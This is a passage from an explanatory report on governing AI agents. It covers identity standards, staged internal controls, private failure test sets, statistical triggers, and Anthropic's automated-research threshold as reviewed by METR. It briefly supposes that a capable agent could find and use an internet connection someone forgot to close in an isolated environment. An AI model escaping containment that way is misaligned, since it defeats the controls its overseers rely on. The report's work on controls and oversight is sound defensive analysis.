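Work on standards has advanced furthest for agents inside a company. In February, Booth and colleagues published a draft paper for a planned NIST project on how to identify agents, grant and delegate access, log agents' actions and track where their data came from. The project will produce a practical guide with worked examples, but its first stage excludes outside agents from untrusted sources, so it won't help the supplier with the $20,000 order. The draft received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing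 Standards for Agent Identity*).

In reply to a separate NIST request for information about securing agents, a community group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), an industry body for login standards, said that identity and access systems were still maturing and did not yet meet the expectations of users and agents. Some pieces are now finished. In September, NIST (2026) completed its guidelines on protecting access tokens, the digital passes that programs present to use a service. Work on agents themselves is less advanced. In October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which offers design principles but is not a standard. A NIST (2026) draft of common terms for attacks on agents is open for comment until 18 December.

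Outside the company, progress is slower. McConvey (2026), in *Agents are going rogue*, reports that several organisations are working on ways to verify agents and obtain human approval. They include GLEIF, which oversees a global system of company identifiers, and FIDO, an industry alliance for secure login. NIST says FIDO's work on linking agents to their users is at an early stage. The intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that the US government has no unified way to establish agents' identities across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harm as less mature than the rest.

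An organisation should therefore not count on having a shared identity system by a particular date. It can build its internal controls on existing standards now. When it deals with strangers' agents, it may have to rely on contracts, known accounts and spending limits for some time.

### Could early standards fix the wrong design?

Agents are changing quickly, so a standard written today might suit them badly in three years and still be hard to replace. The internet has had this problem with the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to announce the routes they offer. The protocol doesn't verify these announcements, so when a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country in 2008, it accidentally took the site down worldwide. A version that can verify routes exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it, partly because each gains little until many others have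 switched.

Chan and colleagues raise this example themselves. It is a good reason for caution about rules that many organisations must share, but a much weaker reason to delay internal controls, because a company can replace its own logging format without waiting for anyone else to agree.

The choice will often be between an early public standard and an early private one. Google has already introduced a protocol for communication between agents, with a number of large companies as partners. If public bodies wait for a better standard, the design with the biggest network may win, and its owner may benefit from keeping it incompatible with rivals. Chan and colleagues compare this incompatibility to a restaurant's inability to move its reviews from Yelp to Google.

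The sensible compromise is to standardise very little at first. However agents change by 2029, a supplier will want to know who is responsible for an order, what that person authorised, when the authorisation expires and where to report a problem. Standards bodies can standardise this information without deciding how agents should plan or negotiate. Commitment devices, which would enforce agreements between agents, can wait because Chan and colleagues expect them to be most useful once agents can negotiate complex agreements. Any shared standard also needs a procedure for replacing it, which the Border Gateway Protocol evidently lacked in practice.

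### What can be built in stages

A company can introduce most internal controls one process at a time. For example, it can give separate accounts to its refund agents this month and to its purchasing agents next month. It can add reversal, data ownership and review in the same way, starting where a mistake would do the most harm.

A company can isolate its environments one at a time, but each one has to be fully isolated before an agent works in it. If someone forgets to close one internet connection, a capable agent may find it, and closing the others will not help. OpenAI moved its workloads into the new environments one at a time, starting with safety research, and kept many of the others paused until they met the new standard.

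Controls on irreversible actions and a way to stop every agent at once have to be ready before any agent takes an irreversible action. Logging can begin with a crude format as long as it covers every agent from its first day. Reviewer training can be gradual, but it has to start early because hiring more people later won't make up for years of missing experience.

A shared system for identifying agents is the hardest infrastructure to build in stages, because it is of little use until many organisations accept it. Companies that already trade with one another could start with a common scheme for their own orders. A company without such partners can at least record a unique identifier and the name of a responsible person for each of its agents, in a format it can later convert to whichever standard becomes common.

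## How can an organisation tell that its plan is out of date?

A company that plans on a certain rate of progress has to notice when agents improve faster or slower than planned. Published measurements may come too late. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model and skips some models. In May 2026 it had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR's test suite also consists mostly of software tasks, so the company needs a test based on its own work.

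### A private set of failures

The most useful tasks to keep are ones that agents have failed, because a later success shows that an obstacle may have gone. Anthropic's CoBench is a test like this, made up of problems that people at the company encountered and solved, excluding those that Claude Mythos Preview could already handle reliably. A model passes a task if it finds the problem's root cause. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores of 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%.

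An ordinary company can start with rejected drafts and abandoned runs. For each task, it should keep the input files, a description of an acceptable result, the model, harness and budget, and a log of every step. It should also record the suspected cause of the failure and a dated forecast, such as a 70% chance that an agent will pass by next June. The suspected cause is often a guess, which somebody can correct later using the full log. According to LayerLens' *The test your agent never took*, the best automated method found the exact step that went wrong only 24.1% of the time on a set of 1,140 failed runs that people had labelled.

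The company should keep the set private so that the answers don't end up in training data. The set should also include a few tasks that agents already pass, in case a new model does worse on them. The company should divide the failures into a small group for adjusting the harness and a larger group that nobody uses for adjustments. *AI Agents That Matter* warns that developers without such held-out tasks can unintentionally take shortcuts.

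The company should rerun the test after every major model release, with several attempts at each task. It should also run the test every six months even if no major model has been released, because a long gap between releases may itself be a sign of slower progress. Each time, it needs to retest the previous model as well, because even an unchanged agent will pass some tasks that it failed on an earlier attempt.

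A fair budget for testing agents is what the company would pay in normal use. The company can then rerun the failed tasks with several times that budget. If an agent passes only with the larger budget, it can do the task but still costs too much for normal use.

Besides success rates, the company should record consistency, cost and how long people spend correcting the work, because success rates alone can lead it to pick the wrong agent. Suppose a job takes an employee an hour and checking an agent's draft takes ten minutes. If the agent succeeds 40% of the time and the employee has to start again after each failure, the job takes 46 minutes on average (10 + 0.6 × 60). With an agent that succeeds only 20% of the time, but whose failed drafts take half an hour to repair, the job takes 34 minutes on average (10 + 0.8 × 30).

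### How many attempts are enough

Suppose the old agent succeeds 20% of the time and the company wants to know whether a new one succeeds 40% of the time. Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* uses a standard formula for the number of attempts each agent needs:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the chance of seeing a difference where there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With rates of 0.2 and 0.4, the top of the fraction is about 3.25 and the bottom is 0.04, so each agent needs 82 attempts.

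Detecting a jump in success rate from 20% to 60% would take only 23 attempts per agent, but detecting a rise from 20% to 30% would take nearly 300. With ten attempts each, a new agent that succeeds twice as often as the old one would still tie with it or lose to it 22% of the time.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but an agent often passes or fails the same task every time. If its attempts at a task are as alike as GPT-5's were on METR tasks near its time horizon, four attempts at each of 20 tasks give only about as much information as 27 attempts at separate tasks. More attempts at the same tasks show whether the agent has improved on those tasks, but the company needs more tasks to learn whether it has improved at that kind of work. Around 80 tasks with two or three attempts each would be a good set. A company with only 20 tasks can detect large jumps and should ignore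 small ones.

Work that people grade by opinion needs even more data. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* found that even five to ten responses per item were too few for many common measures. A decision to accept or reject each result is easier to use than a score out of ten.

Testing more kinds of work makes false alarms more likely. If a company tracks 12 kinds and each has a 5% chance of showing a spurious change, any given release has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. The company should repeat the test with fresh attempts before acting on a surprising result.

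### Triggers

A trigger is a test result that the organisation agrees in advance to act on. Without one, people will use any result to justify continuing or stopping a project, depending on whether they like it.

Suppose agents complete 20% of a company's refund cases today, the company needs 80%, and its system takes nine months to build. The company should start building before agents reach 80%, since they will keep improving during the nine months. With GPT-5's success curve and a doubling time of 3.6 months, agents that complete 50% of the cases when building starts will complete 80% when it ends. With a doubling time of seven months, they would need to complete 66% when building starts. A company that loses more by being late than by being early should start at 50%.

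| Decision | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Agents complete 50% of the test cases, and a second run confirms it | Begin the nine-month build |
| Widen permissions | 300 reviewed refunds in a row without a damaging error | Let the agent pay refunds under $50, and check one in ten |
| Narrow permissions | One damaging error, or a change of model | Review every refund again |
| Postpone | After a year, agents still complete less than 50% | Switch to the seven-month schedule |
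| Stop | A standard product does as well, or 18 months pass without a detectable gain | End the project and keep the test set |

The amounts and dates are examples, but the differences between the rows are deliberate. Permissions widen only after hundreds of good results but narrow after a single bad one. The count restarts when the model changes, because the old results came from a different agent. A company with 100 refunds a day can rebuild the count in three days, but one with five a week would need more than a year, so it should keep reviewing every refund.

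Slower progress takes time to detect. A 20% success rate should rise to 39% in six months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, but to 29% if the doubling time is seven months. An organisation would need about 170 independent attempts to tell these rates apart. After a year, the expected rates are 62% and 40%, and about 40 attempts are enough. With 40 attempts, the trigger for postponing would be wrong at most about one time in eight. A company that gave up after one disappointing release would be wrong far more often.

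### Early warning thresholds

AI developers have the most formal triggers. Their safety policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls these the most common type of threshold, though capability is only an indirect sign of risk. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have published one.

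An early warning threshold sits below the dangerous level so that the developer has time to respond. Google DeepMind uses such alert thresholds, according to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*. The gap between the two levels, called the safety margin, has to cover any improvement between tests and while people build the safeguard, plus any ability that the test fails to draw out.

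A company can calculate roughly how early to start building a control. If it tests every three months and the control takes nine months to build, agents may improve for a year before the control is ready. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, their time horizon would grow tenfold in that year. If the company needs the control before agents can complete a risky task half the time, it should start building when they complete it about 13% of the time, based on GPT-5's success curve. Poor elicitation can make agents look less capable than they are, which is a reason to start even earlier.

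Testing this often can be inexpensive. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable, begins with low-cost tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) discusses how to decide which training runs need more extensive evaluation. A company could run 20 tasks at every release and run the full set only when those results change noticeably.

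### Anthropic's threshold and METR's review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for automated AI research that can be met in two ways. The first is if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The second is if Anthropic were to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving twice as fast as in the fastest extended period of progress before AI contributed much to research, measured over at least three generations of models. In the second case, it must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

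If a model meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI systems check them for problems, and test its models and safeguards more thoroughly. If a risk report covers such a model and its public version omits important evidence, at least one outside reviewer must see the fuller version.

Anthropic had to clarify the wording of its threshold soon after publishing it, explaining that readers could have taken the original to mean either doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress may take a roughly tenfold increase in researchers' productivity, because they also need computing power for experiments and good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly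 12-fold speed-up, so the company would have crossed the threshold long ago if it had meant productivity.

The August risk report describes the threshold as a potential early warning. The danger Anthropic fears most is progress equivalent to multiplying computing power by between 1,000 and 10 billion in a single year. In the policy's example, progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in a normal year and an 81-fold increase in a year at double the pace. By the same calculation, a 1,000-fold increase in a year requires only about 3.1 times the normal pace, so the margin above the warning is narrower than the multiples make it seem.

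In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold, which is meant to be crossed before the danger arrives. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's report gave a central estimate just under two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated that one of the private report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

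Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the private evidence, concluded that Anthropic had crossed it by November. On 9 November, Anthropic published its assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, but called that judgement uncertain. The next day, it announced in a filing for its stock market listing that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

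Nobody could measure the pace well enough to tell 1.97 from 2. When a trigger is this hard to measure, it is better to act once the organisation can no longer rule out that the true value has passed the limit. This will cause some false alarms, so the first response should take little time or money, such as more testing or closer monitoring. Anthropic accepts in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier thresholds with less demanding responses.

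### When the tests are saturated

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it fails tasks that a dangerous model could do. That argument stops working when the model passes nearly all of them, because the developer can't tell from the score whether the model is just beyond what the test can measure or far beyond it. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept its rating for risks from automated research at "low", but with less conviction because its best task-based tests had become saturated.

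Progress becomes harder to detect as a model nears the top of a test. On GPT-5's success curve, doubling the time horizon raises a 50% success rate to 64%, but a 95% rate only to 97%. By the formula above, detecting the first change takes about 200 attempts per agent, and detecting the second takes about 1,400.

Developers therefore turn to surveys, staff opinions and general indices of capability, which are easier to dispute. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, it agreed that the risk was very low but thought the evidence inadequate. It considered a survey of Anthropic's staff too small and the questions too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR relied partly on its own tests of the model and asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators, which give earlier signs of a change.

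Benchmark trends lag behind progress, because a model can be measured only after the research behind it is finished. Zinner points out that Anthropic admitted in November that it had recognised an earlier acceleration only after it happened. A trigger that can depend on expectations avoids that delay, but outsiders then have to trust the forecast. Anthropic has not said which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expects from them.

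An ordinary company can avoid much of this problem by adding harder tasks while agents still fail a third of the old ones, and running both sets for one or two releases. If it runs out of harder tasks, it can measure how many drafts its staff accept without changes.

### False signals

A rise in a public score may not mean better performance on the company's work. *AI Agents That Matter* uses a test of questions about novels to show that a benchmark for comparing models can mislead people choosing one for a product. A much higher public score is a good reason to run the private test early, but no trigger should depend on the public score alone.

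An old harness can cause the opposite mistake. If a new model fails in a harness designed for its predecessor, the company may conclude that agents have stopped improving. The company can check by running every new model in both its own harness and the one the model's developer supplies. If the model passes only in the developer's harness, the company should start by switching off parts of its own.

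Demonstrations mislead when somebody has picked them from many attempts. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so one impressive video may be weak evidence of its success rate. The buyer should ask how many attempts the seller made and who chose the best. But picking from many attempts can be a good way to do a task whose results can be checked. If each attempt costs $2 and a program can identify correct answers, an agent with a 10% success rate delivers a correct result for about $20.

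### Who should decide when signals conflict

Good signals can disagree. Model 2 scored 12.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on CoBench, but was only about a month of progress ahead on Anthropic's general index of capability. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates Model 2's capability because Anthropic built the model for internal work and gave it fewer general skills. For a decision about one kind of work, a company should usually give a test of that work more weight than a general index, if the test has enough tasks.

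At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on risk reports, then inform the board and a separate trust. Both decision-makers work for the company, which has to take on expensive obligations when it crosses a threshold. *Anthropic's Risk Report* of August lists changes to two thresholds since the previous report. Mowshowitz now expects developers to revise a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and wants a much higher bar for changes made while a decision is pending.

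*Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* argues that outsiders should decide instead. It objects that OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement involves a fivefold acceleration with no clear way to measure it. Independence would reduce the conflict of interest, but METR's review suggests it wouldn't settle every case. METR spent more than two months interviewing researchers and studying unreleased models' benchmark scores and Anthropic's internal training metrics, and its staff still could not be sure. A second group of outsiders can't settle the matter either, because of Anthropic's redactions.

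Companies shouldn't let the project team or the supplier decide whether an agent may pay refunds, though most don't need an outside body to decide either. One group should run the tests and report all the results, including the number of attempts. The manager responsible for refunds can then decide whether to start building. Someone responsible for losses and security should also have to agree before the agent's permissions are widened, and any reviewer should be able to suspend the agent at once.

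The manager also needs a rule for results that are still unclear after a second run. One encouraging signal is enough for a cheap, reversible step, such as a two-week prototype. Before an agent gets access to money or confidential files, every important signal should be good, and one unexplained bad result should leave its permissions unchanged. Anyone who wants to change a trigger should have to do so before the next test and give a written reason, because once the results are in, it is too easy to choose a limit that gives the preferred answer.
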